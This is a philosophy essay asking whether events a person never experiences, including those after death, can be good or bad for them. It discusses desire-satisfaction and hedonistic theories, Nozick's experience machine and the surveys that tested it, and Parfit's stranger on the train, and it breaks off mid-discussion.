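# Posthumous Interests and Preferences Satisfied Without Being Experienced

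## How an unfelt event could be good or bad for someone

A posthumous interest is a stake a person has in what happens after their death. People act on such interests when they write wills, ask for deathbed promises or leave funeral instructions, and most parents have one in how their children's lives go. Suppose Ruth dies when her son Sam is six. In her last months she wants above all for Sam to grow up healthy and happy, and at thirty he is well, likes his work and has good friends. Philosophers disagree about whether Sam's happiness was good for Ruth, who never learned of it.

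A living person can also have a wish come true without learning of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, revised July 2026) describes a parent whose child is happy but has travelled so far away that the two can never be in touch again. Anyone who thinks the child's happiness is good for the parent has to explain how someone can gain from something they never feel. Anyone who thinks Sam's happiness was good for Ruth has to explain this too, as well as how she could gain from something that happened after her death.

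Aristotle reported a popular belief that the honour or dishonour of a dead man's descendants can be good or bad for him, just as it can be for a living man who is unaware of it. Soon afterwards, Epicurus held that everything good and bad lies in sensation, which ends at death. Both positions still have defenders.

### Good for Ruth, good, and owed to Ruth

"Good for" has a narrow meaning here. Philosophers use "well-being" or "welfare" for how well a person's life goes for that person, and they distinguish it from other kinds of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a painting by Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Sam's happiness is good for Sam, and most people would also say that it makes the world better. A reader who has never met Sam can agree without being any better off, so the fact that his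 happiness is a good thing does not settle whether Ruth gained from it.

G.E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good for me" makes no sense as a separate notion. If I call my pleasure good for me, he thought, I can mean only that the pleasure is good or that my having it is good. If he was right, then once we agree that Sam's happiness is good, there is no further question about whether it is good for Ruth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being, Moore's argument assumes what it needs to prove, that "good" on its own is enough for every judgement of value. Thomas Hurka revived the challenge in 2021, and Eden Lin answered it in 2025. Most of the literature on posthumous interests assumes that "good for" makes sense.

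Suppose that Ruth's brother promised her that he would pay for Sam's schooling. Most of us think he should keep his word, but even a strong feeling that he should is weak evidence that paying benefits Ruth, because he might have other reasons to pay. Philosophers also disagree about whether the living can harm or wrong the dead. Ernest Partridge held that they can wrong the dead but cannot harm them. James Stacey Taylor denies that they can do either, and many who believe in posthumous harm believe in both. Bak and Willems (2022), in *Contextual Exceptionalism After Death*, a paper on medical research that uses dead patients' data, point out that both camps agree that the living would lose trust in one another if people ignored wills. That gives everyone a reason to treat the wishes of the dead with respect, whether or not the dead benefit.

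### Satisfying a desire and feeling satisfied

"Satisfaction" has two senses, and mixing them up causes much confusion. In ordinary speech, it is the contentment people feel when they get what they wanted. Philosophers of well-being mostly use the word differently. On their account, to want something is to want a proposition to be true, and the desire is satisfied if the proposition is true. On the standard view, as Heathwood describes it in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the desired state of affairs has to occur, but the person who wanted it need not know about it or feel anything.

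Ruth wants Sam to flourish. This desire is about Sam, not her own state of mind. If she had wanted to *watch* him flourish, her death would have prevented that desire from being satisfied. Her wish for Sam also does not depend on her being alive, unlike her wish for a softer pillow.

A person can also feel satisfied while her desire goes unsatisfied. Suppose a well-meaning visitor lies to Ruth, saying that a rich cousin has provided for Sam, when no such cousin exists and the boy will grow up in hardship. Ruth dies feeling satisfied, but her desire for his security is not satisfied. Her last weeks feel to her just as they would have if the story were true.

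### Three families of theories about welfare

Whether any of this is good or bad for Ruth depends on what makes a life go well. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) sorted the answers into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes this division as the standard one but argues for a broader taxonomy. Here "hedonistic" also covers any other theory on which only experience counts.

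**Mental-state theories.** On these theories, only a person's experiences make their life go better or worse. Hedonism, the best-known version, holds that only pleasure is good for us and only pain is bad for us. Jeremy Bentham measured both by how long they last and how intense they are. Some non-hedonists agree that only consciousness counts but think it can be valuable in ways other than being pleasant. All of them would judge Ruth's last months by what she experienced. If her hopes for Sam comforted her, the comfort was good for her. Sam's later happiness adds nothing to it, and it would have been no worse for Ruth if he had fallen gravely ill the week after her funeral. Many people find that hard to accept, but the view is attractive because it can seem just as odd that something could benefit me if I get no enjoyment from it.

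Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well for someone to the extent that their desires are fulfilled, whether or not they feel the fulfillment. Ruth wanted Sam to flourish, and he does, so this is good for her, and very good because she wanted it so much. Some desire theorists add up all the satisfied and frustrated desires in a life, while others ask which whole life the person would most want to lead. The summing version clearly implies that Sam's flourishing is good for Ruth, provided that it counts desires about the time after one's death. The whole-life version leaves more room for argument, since it is not obvious that Sam at thirty is part of any life that Ruth led. Some desire theorists also exclude certain desires, usually because of Parfit's example of a wish for a stranger's recovery.

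The history of this family helps explain how unfelt benefits entered the theory. According to Heathwood, early welfare economists such as A.C. Pigou believed that welfare consisted of states of consciousness. Because they needed something they could measure, they used money as an indirect measure, by way of people's desires and aversions. Later economists dropped the belief about consciousness but kept the measure, and came to treat getting what you prefer as welfare itself rather than a sign of it. Pigou would have considered a satisfied preference that nobody felt a measurement error, but his successors counted it as a benefit like any other.

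**Objective-list and pluralist theories.** On what Parfit calls objective-list theories, certain things, commonly including friendship and knowledge, are good for us whether or not we want them. Pluralists hold that there are several basic goods, which may include pleasure and satisfied desires alongside love, wisdom, honour or running one's own life. Whether Sam's later life benefits Ruth depends on what is on the list. If the list contains only pleasure and knowledge, she doesn't benefit. If it contains success in the things one has devoted oneself to, and she devoted herself to raising him, his later life may benefit her a great deal. On hybrid theories, an item on the list benefits a person only if they enjoy it, or only if they want it. Ruth cannot benefit if the theory requires enjoyment, but she still can if it requires only that she wanted the item.

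### Comparing the life with the life that would have been

A theory of welfare gives the value of a life. To get from there to the value of one event, most writers on death use comparativism: an event is good for you if your life as a whole is better than it would have been without the event, and bad for you if it is worse. Early proponents include Thomas Nagel and Fred Feldman. The 2019 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) has it as a formula:

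V(S,E) = IV(S, world with E) − IV(S, world without E)

S is the person, E is the event, and V(S,E) is the value of the event for that person. IV is the "intrinsic value" of a whole life for the person who lives it, which is the sum of everything in it that is good or bad for them in itself, with the bad counted as negative. The "world without E" is the possible world most like ours in which E does not happen, including whatever else changes as a result.

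The entry's worked example is a cup of coffee. Suppose the drinker's life before the coffee contains goods worth 100 and evils worth −50, the coffee gives an hour's pleasure worth 10, and the rest of life brings goods worth 50 and evils worth −10. With the coffee, the total is 100 − 50 + 10 + 50 − 10 = 100. Without it, and with everything else the same, the total is 90, so the coffee is worth 100 − 90 = 10 to the drinker. The numbers are invented to show the structure of the calculation.

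Now let E be Sam's flourishing, and suppose that without E he would catch a devastating illness soon after Ruth's death. For a hedonist, the difference in value between Ruth's two lives is zero, because the two worlds diverge only after she dies and her pleasures and pains are the same in both. For a desire theorist who counts desires about what happens after one's death, the difference is positive, because a strong desire of Ruth's is satisfied in one life and frustrated in the other. Both can accept comparativism and still disagree about what counts toward IV.

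Comparativism has its own difficulty, which is that it can seem to count too many things as harms. I would be better off if I were a genius, but few would say I am harmed by not being one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death adds a case in which someone decides to give you a winning lottery ticket, then has a stroke and dies before handing it over. Your life is much worse than it would have been, which raises the question of whether that death harmed you. Nagel suggested that missing out on a possibility is not a misfortune if the possibility is too remote. Another suggestion is that only the loss of important goods counts as harm. Neither limit would much affect Ruth's case, because a child's growing up healthy is not a remote possibility, and it mattered to her more than anything.

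### The experience requirement and the existence requirement

Those who deny that Ruth gained anything usually rely on one of two principles. The experience requirement is the claim that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it affects their experience. Bramble argues in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* that this requirement is the right motivation for hedonism. The existence requirement is the claim that nothing can benefit or harm a person at a time when that person does not exist. Bak and Willems, who take both principles from the philosopher Raymond Belliotti, note that many writers read "exist" here as "be alive".

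The existence requirement and the experience requirement are easy to confuse because the dead fail both. A living person can meet the first without meeting the second. For example, a man's wife might come to despise him but pretend to love him for the rest of his life, and he might never suspect. He exists throughout, so the existence requirement gives no reason to doubt that she harmed him. The experience requirement does, because his marriage felt to him exactly as it would have if she had gone on loving him.

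Stephen Rosenbaum proposed a looser version of the experience requirement, on which we can be harmed only by what we *can* experience. The husband could have found out, for instance by coming across a letter, but Ruth could not have found out how Sam was doing at thirty. So a philosopher could accept Rosenbaum's version, agree that the husband was harmed, and still hold that nothing in Sam's adult life is good or bad for his mother.

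Giving up the experience requirement altogether does not settle Ruth's case either. Bak and Willems warn against concluding too hastily that the dead can be harmed because harm need not hurt. Someone who keeps the existence requirement has to place any benefit to Ruth within her lifetime, even though the event that brings it about comes decades later, while someone who drops it has to say who receives the benefit now that she is gone. Philosophers call this the problem of the missing subject, and the proposed answers range from the surviving relatives to the ante-mortem person, Ruth as she was while she was alive.

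## Betrayal never discovered, and Nozick's experience machine

Living people make a cleaner test of whether harm has to be felt, because the problem of the missing subject does not arise for them. The husband whose wife secretly despises him is a variation on a case from Thomas Nagel's *Death* (1970), which argues that dying can be bad for the person who dies. One obstacle to that argument was the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. Nagel pointed out that it implies that if a man's friends betray him, others ridicule him behind his back, and people who are polite to his face despise him, none of this is a misfortune for him as long as he never suffers as a result. Nagel called this a drastic restriction on what counts as misfortune and asked what assumptions about good and evil could lead anyone to accept it.

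### The argument from undiscovered betrayal

Step by step, the case against the experience requirement goes like this:

1. The betrayed man's experiences are exactly what they would have been if his friends had been loyal.
2. His life is still worse for him than it would have been if they had been loyal.
3. If nothing can harm a person without affecting their experience, his life cannot be worse for him.
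4. So something can harm a person without affecting their experience.

A mental-state theorist accepts step 1, which is part of the story, and step 3, which follows from the experience requirement. The theorist objects to step 2, holding that the man had a good life even though his friends behaved badly.

Nagel gave two reasons for accepting something like step 2. One is that people suffer when they learn they have been betrayed, and anyone who thinks betrayal is bad only because of this suffering has to say why they suffer. If betrayal is itself bad for the man, his suffering is easy to explain, because he has learned of something bad that happened to him. But a hedonist can explain the suffering too. People grieve when they hear that an earthquake has killed strangers, and nobody infers that the earthquake harmed the people who grieve. The man cared about his friends' loyalty, and learning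 that he never had it is enough to make him miserable, whether or not the disloyalty had already made his life worse.

Nagel's other reason comes from the example of an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies all his remaining desires. Most people would call this a severe misfortune for the man himself, although he doesn't mind his condition and nobody pities a real infant for being in it. Nagel concluded that a misfortune can depend on a person's history and possibilities, not only on his state at the moment. He also argued that some goods and evils consist in relations between a person and circumstances outside his body and mind, as when someone deceives or betrays him.

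The further step is much weaker than the first, because a brain injury changes nearly everything the man will ever experience. A hedonist who accepts comparativism can call the injury a terrible harm because it deprived the man of decades of richer pleasures, without giving up the experience requirement. So the injury is a good example of a harm that the victim doesn't mind, but not of one that leaves his experience unchanged.

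### Nozick's machine

Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) describes a tank in which you could spend your life floating, wired up with electrodes, while scientists give your brain whatever experiences you like, such as finishing a brilliant novel or getting to know a new friend. Every two years you come out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences. While you are inside, you believe that it is all real. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. In a 1989 version, the choice is for the rest of your life.

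Nozick thought we would not use the machine, and he gave three reasons. We want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them, we want to be a certain sort of person, and we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build. Dan Weijers and Georgia Nicholls set out the resulting argument against hedonism in detail in a talk, Weijers and Nicholls (2018). In shortened form:

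1. A life in the machine would feel much better from the inside than a life in reality.
2. Even when they try to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality.
3. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of *that* is that contact with reality is good in itself for a person.
5. If hedonism is true, only pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves for a person.
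6. So it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false.

The argument works equally well against other mental-state theories, and their defenders can resist it at three steps. Some deny step 2 because they think a better-worded question produces no such majority. Others accept the preference but deny step 3 because they think bias explains it. A hedonist can also accept steps 2 and 3 but object to step 4, since people care about many things that do nothing for their own welfare. The experiments bear on steps 2 and 3.

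### Putting the machine to the test

Nozick assumed that people would refuse to plug into the machine. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tested this by surveying four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84%) preferred reality.

The reasons people gave for refusing make the number of refusals less impressive. According to Lorenzo Buscicchi's survey, *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused had rejected some part of the set-up, for example by worrying that the machine might break down when it is stipulated to work perfectly. Psychologists call this imaginative resistance. Some students cited responsibilities to others, although Nozick had told readers to leave these aside. Another 9% said something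 like "getting out every two years would be depressing", which is a reason a hedonist could give. Weijers also discounted the answers of students who found the machine scary or unnatural. Buscicchi reasonably objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own grounds for refusing it.

Status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, might also explain why people refuse to plug in. Readers of Nozick's question assume they already live in reality, so they might refuse because they are attached to the life they have, whether or not it is real. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this by reversing the question. In his story, which the McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, someone tells you that your brain has been in an experience machine by mistake. You can stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to your real life.

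De Brigard gave different groups of American undergraduates different accounts of that real life, with 24 students per version. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. In a more neutral version, which added only that life outside was not at all like the life they had known, 59% chose to stay. The commonly quoted result that just 13% chose reality comes from the prison version, where it is hardly surprising.

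Half of the people turned down a real and pleasant life in Monaco, which is hard to explain if people care only about reality or only about pleasure. De Brigard concluded that people are averse to abandoning their current life, whether it is virtual or real. He still defends that explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he adds risk aversion. However, his design does not remove status quo bias, because the machine is now the status quo and the bias favors staying connected. His story also explains the unpleasant parts of your life so far as a preface to "a greater pleasure", which gives people a hedonic reason to stay connected.

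Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking 77 students about a stranger, Boris. In the story, Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose reality or the machine for good, and he will not remember choosing. The students had to ignore the effects on his family and friends and say "what is the best thing for Boris to do for himself". About 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's original scenario.

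Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, broke down this shift of about 40 percentage points. Removing distractions from the story while still asking people about themselves accounted for 16 points. Asking about a stranger added 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality added another 12. Status quo bias may well explain a good part of the refusals, but not all of them. In the version Weijers tried to make as free from bias as he could, 45% of students still thought that Boris should give up a much more enjoyable life for a real one.

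### When relationships are at stake

Basil Smith, an early critic of De Brigard, suspected that people choose to stay in the machine to keep the only friends and family they have ever known, whom they would lose by unplugging. If so, the wish to stay need not be a bias, because it can be sensible to want to keep one's relationships for one's own good.

Weijers followed this up with American adults recruited online. They read about a machine that offered far more enjoyable experiences than real life, including contact with enhanced versions of their favourite people, though nobody they met in it would be real. When asked to choose the best option for themselves, 42% of 140 people accepted a permanent place. In a second version, their family and friends had all moved into machines of their own, so participants would have no contact with them in either place. Of the 101 people given this version,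 68% accepted.

Weijers reads the difference as a sign that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. The difference may also bear on Nagel's case. The machine offered the *feeling* of company in both versions, but the real people were still outside only in the first. If people wanted only that feeling, it is not obvious why the presence of the real people should matter so much. But the second version also makes life outside much lonelier, and loneliness is unpleasant, so a hedonist can explain at least some of the difference. Weijers told his subjects to ignore how their choice would affect others, but some of those given the first version may have been unable to.

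Weijers also found that people who reported more depression, or more interest in virtual reality, were more willing to plug in. He had not corrected for the many variables he tested, so this finding is tentative at best. If the link with depression is confirmed, it would fit Buscicchi's remark that people whose lives are full of pain have an understandable reason to want the machine, whatever they think about reality.

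### A pill in place of a tank

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) asked how much of people's reluctance to use Nozick's machine came from the tank and electrodes. They found that 29% of people would accept a short version of the machine, and that 53% would accept a pill that gave them pleasurable experiences. The difference may not be due to the science fiction, because the pill also leaves people in contact with the world. As Buscicchi points out, someone who takes it still sees their real friends and does their real job, and only their feelings don't match what is going on. A person who minds losing touch with other people and with the facts can consistently accept the pill and reject the machine.

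Some philosophers reply that untrained people are bad at thought experiments and that philosophers' judgements deserve more weight. Guido Löhr (2019) tested this. Philosophers gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the experience machine, and were only slightly more consistent than laypeople. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers gave reasons that ignored or embellished the set-up, compared with 39% of the laypeople. One philosopher answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Löhr's result makes it hard for philosophers to dismiss the surveys on grounds of expertise, though it doesn't show that they are wrong about hedonism.

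### Two lives that feel the same

In all these experiments except the reversed ones, the machine offers more pleasure than reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argues that this makes the results useless as a defence of hedonism. Someone who thinks that contact with reality is good for us but that pleasure is better will send Boris into the machine if the difference in pleasure is large enough. Similarly, De Brigard's students preferred the machine to prison much more often than they preferred it to Monaco.

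Rowland therefore changed the story so that Boris would be exactly as happy in either life and the machine would never break down. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland's result has a flaw, which Weijers and Nicholls call the freebie problem. Suppose I am 95% sure that only experience matters for welfare and 5% sure that contact with reality matters too. A real life that feels the same as a machine life might then be better for me and could not be worse, so I should choose it. A group of near-hedonists would therefore choose much as Rowland's subjects did. Weijers and Nicholls make the same point using the desire theory. Someone who believes that only satisfied desires matter should still choose a cheerful life over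 a gloomy one with equally satisfied desires, and nobody would treat that choice as a refutation of the theory.

Rowland also did not let participants answer "it makes no difference", which Buscicchi considers a serious mistake. Rowland replies that he asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. Most said that reality matters in itself, which doesn't sound like hedging. I doubt this fully settles it, since people often make up reasons for judgements they reached in some other way, but their explanations are better evidence than the percentage alone.

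The freebie problem is most serious when people are asked what to choose. In a 2016 version of the argument, Eden Lin instead asks which of two people with experientially identical lives is better off. Somebody who is 95% confident in hedonism should *choose* the real life but say that the two lives are probably equally good. Weijers thinks the two questions are equivalent in most cases. For the next round of experiments, Weijers and Nicholls propose that people rate two strangers' lives from one to ten, a very happy one in the machine and a slightly happy one in reality. This allows ties and makes the real life the less happy one, though it brings back Rowland's worry that pleasure might outweigh reality.

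In a 2021 experiment at a Chinese university, Kiki Inglis removed simulated reality from the scenario. Participants considered a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives constant pure pleasure. Only 5.3% agreed that this was a good future that we should desire to achieve. However, whether a future is good is a different question from whether each person in it is well off, and someone could be repelled by this future while being unsure about the well-being of the people in it.

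### Back to the deceived husband

Nozick's experience machine is very similar to Nagel's case when it is used to compare two lives that feel the same. Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman, from the 1990s, is an intermediate case. Two businessmen die believing that they had loving families, successful firms and the respect of their communities. One was right, but the other had an unfaithful wife, children who were using him and a partner who was robbing the firm. Most people think the man who was right had the better life.

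Weijers (2017), in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, thinks that people's judgement of the businessman's life is no guide to whether unfelt deception is bad for its victim. The freebie problem applies here too. It is also hard to believe that the businessman would notice nothing amid so much deceit, or that his wife's hugs would be as tender as a loving wife's. Everything we know about being cheated on comes from betrayals that somebody discovered, which mostly turned out badly. We also know about the affair while we judge his life, and we cannot set that knowledge aside.

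His replacement case is a married couple, Jenny and Fred, who love talking about their shared atheism. Fred secretly converts to an obscure religion and hides it perfectly until they die together. Because his new faith celebrates marriage, he puts more effort into theirs and makes Jenny happier than she would otherwise have been. Many readers will hesitate over whether her life was worse than that of a Jenny who was never deceived but was less happy. Someone who thinks the deceived Jenny did better can still hold that the deception harmed her, for the reason Rowland gave about Boris, because the extra happiness may have outweighed the harm.

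Weijers mentions that people without philosophical training answer confidently when he asks whether an event they never experience can make their lives go worse. When he then asks the same about an insult behind their back whose effects they never feel, their answer often contradicts the first. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that many people have no settled view for either side to appeal to.

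### Belshaw on harm as change

The arguments so far give reasons to distrust our judgement about the betrayed man. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw offers a theory on which that judgement is wrong. He holds that something harms a person only if it changes them intrinsically for the worse or prevents an intrinsic change for the better. An intrinsic change is a change in the person, rather than in their relations to other things. When a woman in Oslo has her first baby, her brother in Lima becomes an uncle without changing intrinsically. In roughly the same way, when the wife stops loving her husband, she changes, and he becomes a man whose wife despises him.

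Belshaw holds that relational changes alone harm nobody. He concludes that, contrived cases aside, undiscovered betrayal and slander do not harm a living person, and he says the same of events after death. He can still say that the wife thwarted something her husband cared about, since he thinks an event can do that without harming anyone.

I find this the strongest denial because it doesn't depend on the experience requirement. A tumour that grows for years without symptoms is a change in the patient, so Belshaw can count it as a harm before the patient feels anything. He can also agree with Nagel about the brain injury, and he counts death as an adverse internal change too. He disagrees with Nagel when Nagel extends the argument from brain injury to betrayal by a friend.

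His second clause, about prevented changes, also covers most real betrayals. If the friends' contempt deprives the man of a job he would have enjoyed, or of evenings in better company, they have harmed him even though he never finds out why. The account leaves out only betrayals that have no effect on him, and few of us have come across one.

The account's weakness is what it assumes about welfare. Suppose that friendship is good for us in itself, as many objective-list theories hold. Friendship is a relation to another person, so a man with false friends lacks one of the goods of life even if he enjoys their company. His life is then worse than it would have been, which is all comparativism means by harm. To resist this, Belshaw has to deny that friendship is good for us apart from its effects inside us, or else hold that missing out on a great good need not be a harm. People who already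 doubt that friendship matters in this way will find the theory appealing, but others still need an argument about friendship, which a definition of harm does not provide.

### Welfare, or something else people care about

Even if every survey had come out as Nozick hoped, a hedonist could still object at step 4. Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, defends hedonism only as a theory of what is good for an individual, and points out that it is consistent with people having goals other than pleasure and with there being moral or aesthetic values unrelated to anyone's welfare. A woman might refuse the machine because she wants to discover something true, while believing, correctly on this view, that refusing will make her life worse for her. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer make a similar point about pairs of lives that feel the same. Only the real life contributes something to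 the world, so we may be admiring it more than envying it.

Nozick's best answer is probably a question he asked in 1989 about what we would wish for our children. He wrote that few of us would wish them a life of great satisfactions that depended on deceptions they would never detect, with friends who privately sneered at their work and a secretly unfaithful partner. What parents wish for a child for the child's own sake is close to what they think is good for the child, so this question tests views about welfare more directly than asking what I would choose for myself. It doesn't isolate welfare completely, because parents also want their children to accomplish things and be admirable, and might want that even if it left the child somewhat worse off.

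The experience machine is weak evidence against the experience requirement, because people's answers depend too much on the wording and many of them concern tanks, technology or dependants. Undiscovered betrayal is a stronger case. We only have to compare two ordinary marriages, without believing in a machine or giving up the life we have. Worries about freebies and about moral disapproval of the wife are reasons to be cautious about our judgement, but they don't show that the husband lost nothing. If disapproval were the whole explanation, we would be angry with her and have no reason to feel sorry for him, but I think most people do feel sorry for him. A mental-state theorist can consistently call this a mistake, so the case doesn't refute the experience requirement, but it does make the requirement harder to defend.

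David Boonin's argument that events can harm the dead also starts by rejecting the experience requirement for the living. Rejecting it leaves open which unfelt facts matter, and why. A desire theorist can say that the betrayed husband was harmed because he wanted a wife who loved him and didn't have one. But if getting what you want makes life go well, the minority who would happily plug into Nozick's machine seem to be better off in it, which is awkward for the desire theorist. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, accordingly questions the usual assumption that the machine is a problem only for hedonists.

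## Parfit's stranger on the train and which satisfied desires count

People want many things that have little to do with their own lives, and the desire theorist's explanation of the betrayed husband's loss seems to make those things good for them too. Parfit turned this into an objection in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, feeling sorry for him and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it.

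Parfit used the case against the unrestricted desire-satisfaction theory, on which every desire counts, whatever it is about. The theory implies that the stranger's recovery makes the well-wisher's own life go better. Parfit found this implausible and concluded that we should reject the theory. Philosophers know the case as the stranger on the train, although Parfit's appendix mentions no train. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, traces the train to an earlier part of the book, where Parfit first used the encounter as an example of a desire that does not depend on one's continuing to have it.

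### What the unrestricted theory implies

Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, states the theory precisely enough to calculate with:

1. Every satisfied desire is good in itself for the person who has it, and every frustrated desire is bad.
2. A satisfied desire is worth as much as the desire is strong. A frustrated one is worth the same amount with a minus sign.
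3. The value of a life for the person who lives it is the sum of these values.

Suppose a man wanted for years to retire to Florida, with a strength of 10, and now wants to live elsewhere, with a strength of 1. Moving to Florida gives him 10 − 1 = 9, so according to the theory, he should move there. Lukas accepts this result and thinks it seems odd only because of the example, since no real man has only two desires. The result matters for Ruth because all of her desires are past ones by the time Sam is thirty.

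If the wish that the stranger recover has a strength of 5, his recovery is worth +5 to the well-wisher and his death would have been worth −5. By the comparativist formula, the recovery is worth 5 − (−5) = 10.

One objection is that the stranger's recovery has nothing to do with the well-wisher. Lukas replies that the well-wisher benefits from the combination of his wanting the recovery and its happening, not from the recovery alone, and that he is part of this combination. Shelly Kagan raises a deeper objection, close to Belshaw's view of harm. He argues that a person just is a body and a mind, so anything that makes a person better off must change one or the other, and the recovery changes neither.

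Against this, Lukas distinguishes a person from that person's life. An exact copy of you, alone in an empty universe, would share all your internal features but have no children, house or address. He holds that well-being belongs to the life, which includes what the person wanted and whether it happened. To decide what belongs to a life, he suggests asking what a thorough biographer would have to mention. She might well mention that her subject once pitied a sick stranger, but she would probably not feel obliged to find out what became of the stranger.

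Philosophers have added odder examples, such as the desires that the number of atoms in the universe be prime, that Napoleon's favourite colour was blue, and that people in the 29th century flourish. James Griffin noted that Leonardo da Vinci wanted humans to fly, a wish the Wright brothers fulfilled centuries later. Griffin thought a theory that counted this as a benefit to Leonardo had probably gone wrong. Restricting the theory to the desires of well-informed people doesn't help, because a well-informed person can still wish a stranger well.

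Ruth's hope for Sam, like the hope for the stranger, is a wish for someone else's good, and neither Ruth nor the well-wisher learns how things turned out. Anyone who wants to say that Ruth gained and the well-wisher did not needs a rule that distinguishes the two cases.

### Desires about one's own life

Henry Sidgwick counted only what a person desires for himself and left out what he wants for others out of benevolence. Mark Overvold proposed a more exact rule in 1980: a desire counts only if its object can obtain only at times when the person exists. My desire to climb a mountain passes this test, since I cannot climb it without existing, but my desire for the stranger to recover does not.

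Overvold was concerned with a different problem, self-sacrifice. Suppose Ruth could have paid for a treatment that would have given her another good year, but saved the money for Sam's schooling. If she wanted his schooling badly enough, the unrestricted theory implies that she was better off overall, so it is hard to say that she sacrificed anything. Under Overvold's rule, her wish for his schooling doesn't count toward her own good, so she did make a sacrifice. The rule also excludes benefits after death, a result he welcomed. But it would exclude Ruth's wish for Sam to thrive even if she had lived to ninety and watched him do so, because he could have thrived without her. Only her wish to *watch* him thrive would count.

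Parfit proposed the Success Theory, which counts all of a person's desires about their own life, so the stranger's recovery again does not count. Heathwood explains that, unlike Overvold's version, this one allows events after a person's death to settle whether such a desire is satisfied. The verdict on Ruth therefore depends on what she wanted. A desire for Sam to be happy is about Sam, but a desire to succeed as his mother is about her own life, and his adult life is evidence of whether she succeeded, at least where his happiness is partly due to how she raised him. Most parents want both and have never had reason to separate them.

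Parfit admitted that it may be unclear which desires the Success Theory excludes, and Lukas uses this against the theory. In his example, the well-wisher wants to live in a world in which the stranger recovers. This is a desire about his own life, so the theory counts it, yet anyone who dismissed the original wish will dismiss this one too. Lukas concedes that the example may look like a verbal trick. He thinks defenders of the theory must define "about one's own life" in a way that excludes such desires, and he knows of no plausible attempt.

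Heathwood objects that both rules also exclude too much. Some sports fans' desire for their team to win is as strong, and as much a part of who they are, as most of their desires about themselves. A win seems to be a good thing in such a fan's life, though the team could have won without the fan. The example is effective, but fans normally know whether their team won. If a fan falls into a coma the night before the final and never wakes up, it is much less obvious that the victory did him any good. The original example may partly show that it is good to *see* your team win.

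### Aims one has worked for

Griffin thought the important difference was the role a desire plays in someone's life. He wanted the stranger on the train to succeed and his own children to prosper, but only his children's prospering was one of the central ends on which the success of his life depended. T.M. Scanlon made a similar point about a distant star. If the star has the chemical composition you hoped for, that ordinarily does nothing for you, but it might do a great deal for an astronomer who has devoted her life to a theory that the composition would confirm. Simon Keller and Douglas Portmore have also defended views on which it is good for people to achieve the aims they have worked for.

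This rule gives the verdicts most people seem to want. The well-wisher did nothing for the stranger beyond hoping, so he gains nothing. Ruth raised Sam for six years and saved for his schooling, so his happiness is good for her, and the rule doesn't require her to be alive when it comes.

It is hard to say what makes something an aim. Strength of desire is not enough, since Lukas intensely wants the earth to stay in its orbit for the next few days, but this is not one of his aims. He finds it more promising to define an aim as something a person intensely wants and acts to bring about. He then tests that rule with a longer story about the stranger. This time the well-wisher makes the cure his mission, says some encouraging words to the stranger, and chokes to death while enrolling in medical school. Years later, in a distant country, the stranger remembers the words, comes out of a suicidal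 depression, takes his medicine and recovers. The well-wisher wanted to bring about the cure, and he did. Lukas sees no reason why someone who thought the cure irrelevant in the original story should think it relevant in this one.

His story makes it easy to agree, because the contribution is tiny and works by a fluke. Suppose instead that a chemist spends twenty years developing a drug for the disease and dies a month before the trial, which succeeds. Many people who are sure that the well-wisher gained nothing would hesitate to say the same of the chemist. If so, effort does make a difference, though it may have to be a lot of effort.

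The rule's more serious problem is that it leaves out things that matter to people who could do nothing about them. A man who dies in an accident a week before his daughter is born may want her to flourish as much as Ruth wanted it for Sam, but he has had no chance to work for it. Lukas gives another example, which he uses against a different rule. Soviet soldiers abducted your grandfather's sister during the Second World War, nobody heard from her again, and you want it to be true that they did not torture and kill her. Nobody can work toward a fact about the past. If that desire affects how well your life goes, as Lukas believes, then a desire can count even when you have not worked to satisfy it.

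### Wanting something and being drawn to it

Another restriction concerns how people want things. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, you want whatever you are disposed to try to get, so you have some desire to do anything you do voluntarily. In the other sense, you want something if you are genuinely attracted to it. He holds that only desires in the second sense matter for well-being, and that they do so in proportion to the strength of the attraction.

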